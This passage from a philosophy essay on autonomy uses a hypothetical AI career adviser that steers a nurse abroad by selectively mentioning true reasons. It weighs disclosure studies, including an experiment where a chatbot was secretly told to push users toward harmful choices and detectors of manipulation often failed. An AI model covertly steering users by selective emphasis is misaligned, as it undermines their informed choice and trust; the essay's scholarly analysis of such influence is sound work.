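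We can correct this by adding a group of nurses who have no adviser. Suppose 90 per cent of them go. An adviser that favours going can then keep quiet, and 90 per cent of its users will still go. An adviser that favours staying might reduce the figure to 20 per cent. The 70-point gap between the two advisers shows that they could change many nurses' minds, but the quiet one did not, because just as many nurses go without an adviser. If only 40 per cent would go without an adviser, one that raises the figure to 90 per cent has changed many nurses' minds.

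Robyn Repko Waller holds, roughly, that a person deserves less praise or blame for an action if someone else effectively intended it and actually intervened to bring it about. De Marco and Cyr object that her conditions also cover a friend who suggests a chocolate bar, and so cannot distinguish the friend from Diana. Garnett's measure can distinguish them, because a friend's suggestion usually makes little difference to the probability and we rarely mind it.

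The goal-reversal test can also fail when an influencer succeeds by luck. De Marco and Cyr describe an inexperienced neurosurgeon whose first attempt turns a kind woman called Nelida into a killer, as he intended. Most of his later patients die, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. If he had wanted Nelida to do something else, he would probably have failed, so the test would not detect control. Yet she seems no more responsible than Sally. As with Natalie, the better explanation is that the operation bypassed her judgment, regardless of the surgeon's skill.

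The same verdict seems right when a clumsy adviser succeeds by luck. Suppose it tries to get Ruth to go abroad and happens to mention a reason that she assesses for herself and finds convincing. If it would not have known how to get her to stay, had it wanted to, her wish to go does not seem subject to its will.

### Influence with no aim for the person

Systems can also change what people want without aiming to. An adviser rewarded for long conversations might learn that travel stories keep nurses talking. Suppose 60 per cent of the nurses who use it go abroad to work, compared with 40 per cent of nurses who have no adviser. The adviser has no goal about where nurses work, so there is none to reverse. If we rewarded it for short conversations instead, perhaps fewer nurses would go, but that would not show that it had been trying to send them abroad.

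Yaffe's idea of correcting someone who strays helps to separate the cases. If Ruth had wanted to stay at home and had talked about it for an hour every evening, this adviser would have had no reason to change her mind. It would have intervened only if she had started saying good night early. The adviser tracks how long she talks, so she may be subject to its goal in that respect, but her wish to go abroad is a side effect.

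On Garnett's account, such side effects are not subjection, because subjection depends on what the influencer intends. Deery and Nahmias, however, allow a cause with no aim to be the source of an action. Tierney and Glick quote a passage in which Deery and Nahmias suppose that the noise of a lawnmower is more closely connected with a woman's failure to help a person in need than her own thinking is, and suggest that she may then be less responsible for walking past. Similarly, an adviser with no goal for Ruth might be the source of her decision if its stories explained that decision better than her own deliberation did.

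An influencer's goal for one person can also determine what happens to another. De Marco and Cyr describe Mac, who is driving to his next target with a machine programmed to give someone a killer's values. His coffee cup falls on the button as a bus passes, and the signal changes a passenger, Claudia, whom he was not trying to affect. If Mac had wanted his target to become generous, he would have programmed a different signal and Claudia would have become generous too. Her values depend on his goal for someone else, but he would not correct her if she strayed from them. The goal-reversal test alone would not distinguish Claudia from an intended target, so it has to be combined with Yaffe's question of whether the influencer would correct the person.

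A company can also turn a side effect into a goal. Suppose it notices that long conversations with its adviser lead more nurses to move abroad, charges foreign hospitals for the extra recruits, and would retrain the adviser if the effect disappeared. The nurses' wishes now follow the company's goal, even if the adviser is still rewarded only for keeping them talking. An auditor who reversed the adviser's reward but ignored the company's contracts would test the wrong goal.

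## Disclosing the influence

The company that charges foreign hospitals for recruits could tell the nurses about the arrangement. Ruth could then take the company's incentive into account or find another adviser. Many people who dislike hidden influence think disclosure would remove most of what is wrong with it.

### What an influencer could disclose

The company could tell Ruth that the adviser is an AI system, which she already knows. It could disclose the adviser's aim, which is to get her to go abroad, or its method, which is to make whichever true remark seems most likely to persuade her that evening. It could list what the adviser left out, including fifteen reasons for staying. Or it could give her an estimate of what she would have chosen without the adviser. If 40 in every 100 similar nurses go abroad when they have no adviser, and 90 do when they have one, at least 50 of those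 90 would have stayed without it.

Ruth can tell from the adviser's aim which way its advice leans, but not how far. The adviser raised fifteen points for going and five against, when there were twenty on each side. If there had been only five against, it could have made the same remarks, and going would have been the better choice. Knowing that the adviser wants her to go doesn't let Ruth distinguish these two situations, but a list of what it left out would.

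Knowing only that a message comes from an AI system seems to make even less difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans messages about public policy that an AI model had written. They told some participants that the author was an AI model, told others that it was a human expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. This may be a sensible response, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it.

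### An argument for disclosure

The argument for disclosure goes roughly as follows. If Ruth knows what the adviser is doing and why, its influence is not covert, so she can correct for it or stop using the adviser. If she could do either and still wants to go, she has accepted the influence, and her wish has full authority.

How covert the influence remains depends on what counts as telling her. In 2011 a House of Lords committee considered whether a government trying to change people's behaviour should tell them directly or just make sure that a perceptive person could notice the attempt. The committee thought telling people directly was ethically better but accepted the weaker standard, partly because telling them might make the attempt less effective. An unread page in the adviser's settings might meet that weaker standard.

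A direct notice can also steer nurses if the company chooses its wording and timing. Suppose the company tests fifty accurate notices and keeps the one after which most nurses still go abroad. That notice might describe the fee as "support from our partner hospitals" and appear among the privacy terms in Ruth's first week, when she isn't thinking of leaving. She would have the information, but the company would have chosen how to present it for the same reason the adviser chooses its remarks.

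Ruth could ask the adviser questions instead of waiting for a notice. Tarsney discusses a suggestion from Evans and colleagues that people ask a truthful AI system whether they would change their minds after researching a topic for a day. He replies that a capable system might discourage the right questions by winning more trust than it deserves, or give misleading answers that contain no outright falsehoods. An unwary person might also never think to ask.

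Even with complete information, Ruth may not be able to correct for the influence. As we saw with the trial visit, a perfectly rational person can know exactly how an adviser designed an inquiry and still be more likely to do what the adviser is steering them toward.

The last step of the argument assumes that her acceptance is independent of the adviser. But the adviser may have taught her to tolerate its reward, which is why Garnett's conformity of wills condition also covers the source of her failure to object. It would be better to give her a notice on the first day and another on the day she resigned. The first would reach her before the adviser could prepare her for it, but she would have little reason to care about the reward yet. The second would seem much more relevant, but by then the adviser would have had a year to influence her reaction.

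### Defaults that people know about

Much of the evidence on whether people can correct for an influence they know about concerns defaults, the options that take effect if someone does nothing. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark", which suggests that people will resist them once they notice them.

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a hypothetical advance directive, a form on which people say what medical treatment they want if they become too ill to speak for themselves. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50. The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.

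The form asked about five treatments, such as resuscitation and dialysis, and the researchers had already ticked an answer to each question. They randomly gave some people a form that favoured prolonging life and others a form that favoured comfort. They explained this to some participants before they began and to the rest only after they finished. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows the percentage who chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

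| | Comfort ticked on first form | Prolonging life ticked on first form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |
| Second form, warned before the first | 53.8 | 45.4 | 8.4 |

The warning weakened the default's effect but did not eliminate it. Telling people afterwards and letting them start again on a blank form did not eliminate it either.

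Treating this remaining effect as informed acceptance would be a mistake. Participants knew that other people had received the opposite defaults, so the ticks gave them no hint about which treatments were wise. If everyone had fully corrected for the defaults, the two groups should have given similar answers on the second form. Taken at face value, the 11-point gap means that, on a typical question, at least 11 people in 100 gave an answer that depended on which form they happened to receive. They gave these answers after the researchers had just told them about the defaults and given them an easy chance to change their minds.

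Loewenstein and colleagues are not sure why the effect lasted. The first form may have led people to think about the treatments in a way that made the default seem reasonable. People may also have wanted to be consistent, or may not have bothered to think again. The first explanation would be the most troubling for a test of endorsement, because people would have sincere reasons for answers that came from a random default.

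The choices were hypothetical, and after a warning the defaults had a statistically significant effect only for dialysis and for the five treatments combined. The defaults also did not clearly affect answers to a more general question about the goal of care, where more than three-quarters of people chose comfort whichever form they received. People who already know what they want may need little protection from a default.

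Disclosure made no clear difference in a laboratory experiment with real money either. Students in Rotterdam and Hamburg each received €10 and could give some of it to a fund that buys and retires permits for carbon emissions. Those who saw no suggested amount gave €1.82 on average, while those who saw a preselected gift of €8 gave €2.95. Those who were also told that the preselected amount might influence their decision gave €3.04. Explaining that the preselected amount was meant to encourage larger gifts had no significant effect.

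*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviewed this kind of research and concluded that nudges generally stay effective when people have a good chance to notice and understand them. It also describes an exception where greater openness cut the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 per cent. A meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that openness made nudges more effective at changing behaviour. But 88 per cent of the results concerned defaults, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

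Loewenstein and colleagues call their result good news because it suggests governments can be open about nudges without losing much of the benefit. The result is less welcome to anyone who hopes openness will protect people from an influencer. Both views can be right if people approve of what a nudge promotes. Someone who is happy to give to charity has no reason to resist a default that encourages it, so we learn little from the charity and climate experiments about how well she could resist if she wanted to.

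### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

People have more reason to resist an adviser who profits from their decision. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers were paid more if the guesses were accurate, and others if the guesses were high. When the advisers paid for high guesses had to disclose how they were paid, they suggested even higher values. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

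A reward could have the same effect on an AI adviser. If nurses who have read a notice become harder to persuade, training will favour whatever still persuades them. The company's notice might then make nurses more cautious but also make the adviser more one-sided. To learn whether the notice protected anyone, a researcher would have to let the adviser adapt to it before testing, because an adviser trained without the notice would not show this problem.

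Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites 2013 research by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain in which people complied more with advice even though they distrusted it. Once an adviser admits to an interest, refusing the advice may feel like an accusation. That pressure might be weaker with a machine, but Ruth could still feel it after a year of friendly conversation.

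### Warnings during a conversation

The clearest success for disclosure is a tool that warns people while a chatbot is manipulating them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people in the US asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The researchers had secretly instructed it to push each person towards something harmful, such as high-risk investments for someone who wanted help with money.

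About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, whenever a reply used a manipulative tactic, a small tag below it named the kind of pressure. Participants could click to see the words that applied the pressure, an explanation of how the tactic might work on them, and the hidden incentive it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

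Participants rated a belief related to their topic from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot. Those who used the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less. The difference between the groups was half a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider a medium effect.

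These warnings disclosed much more than the notes about defaults did. They covered both the aim and the method, and they appeared beside the words in question. They also gave people a strong reason to resist, because the chatbot was working against them. Everyone in the warned group received all these features together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

It is also unclear how well the warnings helped people separate good advice from bad. Nobody in the experiment received warnings about an honest chatbot, so participants may have discounted everything this one told them. If Ruth reacted that way, she would escape the adviser's influence but also lose a lot of accurate information about the post. Because the experiment covered only one conversation, it could not show whether people would start to ignore the warnings after a few weeks.

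Warned participants disputed the substance of the advice about six times as often as they questioned the chatbot's motives. About 40 per cent of their messages showed no resistance. The researchers worry that a warning tool could become a "protective honeypot", which alerts people to manipulation but also makes them think it is safe to keep talking. In some cases it might be better to help them leave the conversation.

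The form of a disclosure matters too. In an earlier version, a panel beside the conversation listed every tactic and incentive found so far. When the researchers watched 12 people use it, the participants mostly ignored the panel, which some described as overwhelming, and paid more attention to the short tags. A company that wanted its disclosure to have no effect could therefore list everything in a very thorough panel.

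Such a tool would be hard to use on a system that did not cooperate. The tags came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it named any tactic it was about to use. A separate language model that was asked to identify tactics from the text alone agreed with two human judges little more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other.

Better detection of tactics might still direct warnings to the wrong conversations. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured changes of belief in 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, some of whom used a version with a hidden incentive. Four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion gave results that did not track how far people's beliefs moved. A tool built on these methods might flag a clumsy appeal to guilt that changed nobody's mind and miss the influence of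 well-chosen facts presented over a year.

Shen and colleagues also asked language models to predict the changes of belief directly. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, though some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it. Even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people. But a warning based on these predictions would at least give Ruth an estimate of what she needs to know, which is how much the conversation is likely to change her mind.

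### Rules for developers

Some AI companies use disclosure as a test of how their systems should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Claude only has to imagine the disclosure, so it can apply the test before anyone reads its reply.

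Under the rule, reluctance to disclose an influence counts against it, but willingness to disclose it doesn't show that it is acceptable. This is sensible, because an adviser that had taught Ruth to tolerate its motives could disclose them comfortably. An adviser might also have learned in training to favour certain remarks without an accurate idea of why it chose them, so it would have no reason to be reluctant.

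The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to its models' behaviour, addressed steering directly, without relying on imagined disclosure. They prohibited the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant viewpoints. This rule covers what Ruth's adviser did if an aim that the company rewarded in training counts as the adviser's own.

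The European Union's legal duty to disclose is narrower than either company's rule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Ruth has always known that her adviser is an AI, so this disclosure would give her no new information. Article 50 contains no general requirement to tell her what the adviser is rewarded for or which considerations it left out.

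### When someone else makes the disclosure

A company has a reason to choose the notice that loses it the fewest recruits, but an independent body, such as a regulator or a patients' charity, does not. The independent body could warn Ruth before her first conversation and again before she resigned. If it had data on nurses with and without the adviser, it could also tell her how many more go abroad when they use the adviser, a figure the company might prefer not to publish.

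To do this, an independent body needs information that only the company has. Tarsney proposes three requirements that would supply some of it. Anyone who publishes AI-generated content would have to identify the exact version of the model, the prompt that produced the content, and the model's full unedited output. People could reach these details through a code attached to the content. Embedding so much information in a short text is difficult, so he thinks companies would probably have to keep records that others could check.

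The prompt would show whether someone had told a system to mislead people, but it might reveal little about Ruth's adviser. The adviser learned to favour going abroad from the reward it received in training, so its prompt could be an innocent instruction to help nurses think about their careers. Identifying the version would be more useful, since an auditor could test that version on many simulated nurses and see which way its advice leaned. To learn why, the auditor would also need the training records and the company's contracts with hospitals.

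Tarsney also suggests "defensive systems", AI systems that assess what another system has written and add relevant context. One of these could read the adviser's remarks each evening and tell Ruth which considerations the adviser had left out. This would help her more than a notice about the reward, because she would not have to guess how much to discount what she had heard. Tarsney would train such systems to move people towards the conclusions they reach after long inquiry, or to give responses that people find helpful once they have investigated for themselves. Regulators might provide the systems, or charities might offer them as browser extensions.

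A defensive system also influences people, because it selects which context to add. A nurses' union that wanted to stop its members emigrating might build one that was stricter about advice to leave than about advice to stay. Tarsney would accept a law requiring the use of defensive systems only if there were very strong assurances that their training was politically and ideologically neutral. He suggests, for example, taking human feedback from a random sample of the population. Auditors could also check whether a system added as much context to one-sided advice to stay as to one-sided advice to leave.

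If Ruth first used such a system at the end of the year, it could give her the fifteen missing reasons for staying, but she would weigh them with whatever love of adventure the adviser had encouraged. If she had used it from the first evening, she would have heard the case for staying while her love of adventure was still forming.

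## Limits on what an autonomous person may want

Learning the missing reasons can help a person only if she can still give them weight. Susan Babbitt argues that Hill's Deferential Wife would go on putting her husband first even if she reasoned well, had complete information and vividly imagined the consequences of every choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babbitt thinks this is because servility has become part of the wife's sense of self. If so, telling her the missing reasons would not change her preference, and any criticism of it has to be based on what she wants or how she regards herself.

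Substantive conditions limit what an autonomous person may want in different ways. Some rule out preferences because of their content. Others require certain attitudes to oneself, such as a sense of one's own worth. Still others require the ability to see what is right or valuable. A person with that ability can still choose badly, but whether she has it depends on what is valuable as well as on how her mind works.

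There is a simple argument that such conditions should resist a capable influencer:

1. An influencer gets a preference through a procedural test by changing the person's psychology or planning around it.
2. Whether an end is worth wanting does not depend on her psychology.
3. Therefore an influencer cannot get a bad end through a substantive test by changing her mind about it.

The wife's husband could spend twenty years teaching her to love serving him, and on this argument her preference would still fail.

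The second premise is doubtful if "worth wanting" means good for the person. People form adaptive preferences by adjusting to poor options, like the fox who decides he doesn't want the grapes he cannot reach. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform people. An influencer that transformed someone might therefore make an end good for her. Ruth, for example, could have changed enough between January and December that life abroad went from being bad for her to being good for her.

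An influencer could also change the circumstances that make a preference bad. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) discusses Uma Narayan's example of women who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine that would lose its appeal if they did not look pure. While they have no other income, a preference for veiling serves them well. Whoever controlled the local jobs could make many other preferences serve people well in the same way.

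The premise is easier to defend when the fault in a preference is moral. If it is wrong to regard oneself as less than equal to other people, it remains wrong even if one gains a new personality or a steady income.

### Preferences that come from oppressive norms

Natalie Stoljar's case for limits on content begins with what she calls the "feminist intuition", that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* (Lee 2022) explains how Stoljar applies it to a study by Kristin Luker. Luker interviewed women who knew about contraception and could get it but still had unwanted pregnancies, which they ended by abortion. She concluded that they had weighed the pros and cons and taken a rational risk. But the considerations they weighed included the ideas that it is unseemly for a woman to plan for sex and that bearing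 children makes her worthier.

Stoljar argues that these women would pass the usual procedural tests because they endorse their motives, understand them and hold them consistently, and nothing inhibits their reflection. If the feminist intuition is right, the tests leave something out. Stoljar's explanation is that the women have accepted something false about their worth and, having absorbed it, can no longer see that it is false.

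Elizabeth Sperry doubts that all the women had absorbed the norms Stoljar attributes to them. In the 1960s, a woman who wanted to marry might have known that men valued proof of fertility and acted on that knowledge without sharing their view. One interviewee stopped using contraception because the responsibility kept her from enjoying sex. Lee accepts that Stoljar may have misjudged such women, but thinks Stoljar's account could still be right about those who did hold the norms.

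Sperry's point also suggests how an influencer could get around the condition. The same conduct can come from an oppressive norm or a respectable motive, so an influencer that cares only about the conduct can encourage the respectable motive. For example, an adviser rewarded for pregnancies could talk every evening about how tiresome contraception is, without ever mentioning a woman's worth.

Ruling out deferential conduct, whatever the motive, would stop the influencer but would also condemn many harmless choices. Many people dress to please a husband or move for his career without being servile. The Deferential Wife's choices are objectionable only as a pattern. An influencer could build that pattern from preferences that nobody would forbid individually, so the condition would have to apply to the wife's life as a whole.

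No sensible limit on content would forbid Ruth from wanting either to stay or to go, so such a limit would not restrict her adviser. It might even help the adviser. Suppose Ruth's main reason for staying was that a good daughter lives near her mother. Stoljar's standard might treat this as an oppressive norm of femininity, in which case Ruth's original wish to stay would lack authority, but the wish to go that her adviser cultivated would have it.

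### Self-worth and self-trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Benson's case of gaslighting, in which a physician treats his wife's temperament as a mental illness. She is excitable, imaginative and prone to emotional outbursts in public. She trusts her husband, and the medical establishment of her day agrees with him. She becomes disoriented and loses her sense of her own worth, but she doesn't resist, because the reasons come from a science that she and everyone around her respect. Benson holds that her ability to reason is intact but that she lacks autonomy, because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does.

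In *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, Allen defends the rival view that a person acts freely if she would accept, on reflection, the process that formed her motive, however self-destructive the motive is. Someone who holds this view could say that the wife would have rejected the process if she had known that the diagnosis was worthless. That seems true, but perhaps nobody she could have asked knew that the diagnosis was worthless. Applying the test would then mean assuming she had medical knowledge that her society lacked.

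Requiring self-worth excludes influencers that work by belittling people, but it is much less effective against one that builds them up. Each evening, Ruth's adviser could praise something she had really done well on the ward. If confident nurses are more willing to emigrate, training will favour such praise, which will raise both her sense of her own worth and the probability that she goes.

A person can also have this sense of worth while holding the norms that worried Stoljar. Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about her looks and spends a great deal of time and money on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she may feel fully competent to answer for this, because she believes the fashion industry's standards rightly apply to her. She would then pass Benson's test.

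Carolyn McLeod's requirement of self-trust is harder to satisfy by flattery, because the trust must be justified. Someone who overestimates her competence in a given context does not meet it. Ruth might also fail it. She trusts her judgment about the post, but she based that judgment on fifteen points for going and five against, and she doesn't know why she heard those twenty. Of the conditions on self-regard, McLeod's fits Ruth's case best. But Ruth's trust is misplaced only if the selection was unfair, so applying the condition requires the same standard of fair selection that the procedural conditions needed.

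### Being able to see what is valuable

JoJo, the tyrant's son in Wolf's example, has plenty of self-worth, although he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Wolf holds that a free and responsible person must also be sane, meaning able to tell right from wrong and to appreciate the world for what it is. In her view, nobody chooses the values they grow up with, but JoJo's are mistaken and he cannot help that.

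*Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010) tested whether other people share Wolf's judgment. Students rated how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read only about his crimes gave him 5.8 on average, while those who also read about his upbringing, in a country cut off from the outside world, gave him 4.77. The difference was statistically significant, but the second group still thought he deserved a good deal of blame.

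The survey is evidence about blame, not about whether a preference has authority. Nobody owes JoJo help with torturing people, but his victims' claim not to be tortured is enough to explain why. His case is therefore weak evidence about whether a harmless preference loses authority when the person who holds it cannot see what is valuable.

Competence to see value is nonetheless harder to fake than self-worth. An influencer that steered Ruth towards something worthless would have to leave her able to see that it was worthless, and she might well notice. The ability protects her much less when both options are good. She can see the value of nursing abroad and the value of living near her family, and the adviser only has to influence which of them she thinks about. Wolf's condition was not meant to exclude this kind of influence, since JoJo would have counted as sane if his father had used equally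 thorough methods to make him love justice.

Somebody also has to judge who is competent. Benson's early account took the standards for this from the people and institutions a person is connected to through friendship, family, work and neighbourhood. Those standards may be oppressive, and an influencer that also talked to Ruth's relatives and colleagues could change the standards they judged her by. Wolf's standard is objective, so no influencer can change it. But anyone who applies it has to rely on their own opinion of what is valuable, which an influencer may have shaped.

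Lee raises a different objection, using Diana Meyers's example of a man who beats his wife and respects himself for it. The man has accepted a false norm and cannot see its cruelty, so on Stoljar's account he lacks autonomy just as an oppressed woman does. Lee finds this implausible because the man's position in society gives him advantages that the woman's denies her, and a test of inner competence does not account for them.

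### Who writes the list

Someone has to set any limit on what an autonomous person may want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, worries that AI systems could become very good at satisfying wants they helped create, and proposes judging such systems by what they add to people's lasting capability to flourish. This requires deciding whose flourishing counts, which parts of life matter, what to compare the result with, how far ahead to look, where to set the minimum, and who may legitimately make these decisions. Ruan wants people to make these choices openly before they put the theory into formulas.

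An influencer could affect each of these decisions. The company behind Ruth's adviser could accept limits but support a list on which leaving one's family for work never counts as a loss. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI systems could win some support for such a list, at least for a while.

Societies could fix the list before capable influencers can affect it, but they would then be unable to correct its mistakes. Respectable medical opinion supported Benson's physician, and anyone applying a list based on that opinion would have judged his wife ill. It seems better to keep the list short and limit it to ends that people with very different outlooks already condemn, such as slavery. A short list gives an influencer fewer points to dispute, but it also permits more of the outcomes an influencer might want.

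### The costs to neutrality and respect

Even a short list of forbidden preferences gives up content neutrality, which many liberals and feminists value because it protects people from others who think they know better. A defender can reply that banning a few extreme ends still permits nearly every way of life. That reply is fair for a ban on preferring slavery but weaker for Stoljar's condition, which could cast doubt on any preference influenced by traditional ideas about women.

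The other cost falls on people whose choices fail the test. Khader argues that a theory of autonomy should help to limit paternalism, and that overriding oppressed people's choices often makes their situation worse. It supports the view that they are poor judges of their own interests, and it can deprive them of things they depend on, as closing the shrine would. It also silences people who may know better than any reformer how a proposed change would affect them. Khader's main targets in this paper are theories that make good social conditions part of autonomy, but these reasons also count against calling people non-autonomous because of what they want.

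Treating autonomy as a matter of degree can soften the verdict. Marilyn Friedman considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because she really cares about religious norms of marriage. Friedman thinks the woman's preference to stay can reach the threshold for autonomy, but that she is less autonomous than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. On this view, others could offer to help her leave while still giving weight to her wish to stay.

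Khader separates the two judgments altogether, holding that an adaptive preference can be bad for a person's flourishing and still be autonomous. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* argues that public institutions should intervene by deliberating with the people concerned, and should aim at the flourishing those people deeply want. This avoids much of the disrespect, but it also means that the badness of a preference is no longer a test of whether it is the person's own. That badness could still justify rules for influencers. For example, a regulator could forbid advisers to promote servility without judging whether the people who listened to them were autonomous.

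Rosa Terlazzo has proposed that the requirement apply to the options a person had, not to the one she prefers. A woman with several decent options could then autonomously choose a life of deference. This is more respectful and closer to neutral, but it protects her less, because an influencer could leave all the decent options open and steer her towards the worst of the others.

Some of the worst cases may not require a limit on what an autonomous person can want. Metz (2025) explains the damage cults do to their members as a kind of unlearning of agency, without calling the cults' beliefs false or relying on an objective theory of well-being. Metz finds the same damage in abusive relationships and, less often, in religious, military and corporate settings. If that explanation works, it covers people whose agency an influencer has worn down, but it would not cover Ruth, who has spent a year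 practising hers.

### A floor under the outcome

A simple example shows how much protection a limit on content gives. Suppose Ruth has four options, the people who wrote the list know what each is really worth to her, and the adviser can get her to want any of them.

| | Worth to Ruth | Adviser's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near her family | 8 | 0 |
| Nurse abroad | 7 | 6 |
| Agency work with long night shifts | 5 | 8 |
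| Live-in post she cannot leave without her employer's consent | 1 | 10 |

With no limit, the adviser steers her into the live-in post, which is worth 1. If the list rules out anything worth less than 4, the adviser does best by steering her into the agency work, which is worth 5. This improvement does not depend on anyone detecting the adviser's methods.

This protection also depends on somebody acting on the list. The adviser can still make Ruth want the live-in post. A substantive condition implies only that her wish would lack full authority, which protects her if, for instance, courts refuse to enforce the contract.

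Among the options above the limit, Ruth's preference still follows the adviser's reward. If the rewards were reversed, the adviser would lead her to prefer staying near her family, and both preferences would pass. Raising the limit to 6 would move her from agency work to nursing abroad, but the reward would still determine which permitted option she wanted. Only a limit above 7 would prevent the adviser from steering her, but it would leave her a single permitted option, so whoever set the limit would have made the choice for her.

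## Social relations as a condition of autonomy

The worst of Ruth's four options was a live-in post that she could not leave without her employer's consent. A relational theorist objects to the position the post would put her in, rather than to the desire for it, because her employer would decide whether she could go home, however much she wanted the post and however she came to want it.

### Causes and constituents

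Nearly everyone agrees that people need other people to become autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jennifer Nedelsky's remark that autonomy is made possible by "not isolation, but relationships" with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, explains that this can be a claim about causes. On a causal view, autonomy consists in a person's mental states and capacities, and good relationships matter because they help to produce those states and capacities. On a constitutive view, autonomy consists partly in the relationships themselves, so any definition of autonomy must mention them.

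The causal and constitutive views can differ about two people who have the same state of mind but are in different positions. Suppose two nurses work abroad, and one nurse's employer has locked away her passport. She hasn't noticed, because neither nurse has thought of leaving. On a causal view, they are equally autonomous until the missing passport affects how one of them thinks, but on a constitutive view, the nurse without a passport may already be less autonomous.

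This difference affects what an influencer can achieve by talking. If social relations matter only for their effect on the mind, an influencer can try to produce that effect by other means, as Ruth's adviser did by giving her a year's practice in reflection. But if autonomy also depends on a person's actual circumstances, talking to her is not enough, because it doesn't give her access to a passport locked in a drawer.

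### Power over one's own affairs

Marina Oshana has the best-developed constitutive view. Oshana (2006) denies that controlling one's motives is enough for controlling one's life. On Baumann's reading of Oshana, an autonomous person must be able to reason well and regard herself as worthy of directing her life, but she also needs a certain social position. She must be able to manage the important parts of her life even if other people or institutions try to coerce her. She must have adequate options, whether or not she minds lacking them, and at least one must let her keep her autonomy. And she must be able to pursue goals that differ from those of the people with influence over her, without a risk of reprisal serious enough to deter her.

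In one of Oshana's examples, a woman living under the Taliban is not allowed to earn her own living, has no legal custody of her children, and can travel only with a male relative and with permission. Oshana holds that this woman lacks autonomy even if she endorses her way of life. By contrast, a newly released prisoner who would rather be back in his cell can be autonomous, because nobody now controls his daily affairs. Oshana's account therefore places no direct limit on what people may want.

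Her account concerns a person's life as a whole. Someone could lack autonomy in that sense and still have a particular desire that was her own, so the account doesn't by itself settle whether Ruth's wish to go abroad has authority. We may learn more from a person's sincerity when she could safely have said something else. If Ruth could leave the adviser, check what it told her and argue with it, all with little difficulty or risk, other people have more reason to take her wish at face value. If she could do none of these things, her family would be in a similar position to Pettigrew's visitor, whose host had learnt always to give way.

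### Freedom that does not depend on good will

Oshana takes part of her account of independence from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but only because the master lets him. Stoljar's *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism* (2017) gives the example of young African-American men in a place where the police stop them arbitrarily. They have no security against being stopped, even on days when no officer stops them.

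Pettit defended this view in a 2011 article on Isaiah Berlin. Berlin had concluded that a free person must have other doors open besides the one she wants to go through. If people were free whenever nothing frustrated their desires, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want to stay in his cell, which Berlin thought absurd.

Pettit applied the same reasoning to whoever controls the doors. If a person were free as long as nobody blocked any of them, a prisoner could free himself by flattering the guard into leaving every door unlocked. Pettit found this just as absurd, because the doors would stay open only while the guard was in a good mood. He argued that ingratiating oneself with the powerful cannot make one free any more than adapting one's wants can.

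Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who understand freedom as the absence of interference, reply that the flatterer can go through the door but cannot both go through it and stop flattering the guard. Interference would prevent that combination, so we can explain his lack of freedom without the idea of domination. This seems right about a guard who needs constant flattery, but it works less well for one who is kind by nature and would probably never lock the door whatever the prisoner did. In both cases, though, the prisoner is less secure than someone with his own key.

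The argument about adaptation shows why steering someone's mind cannot make her free in this sense. An influencer might get a prisoner to love his cell, endorse that love and defend it with good reasons, but he would still be locked in. But Ruth's adviser changed which option she wanted, and the others stayed open to her all year.

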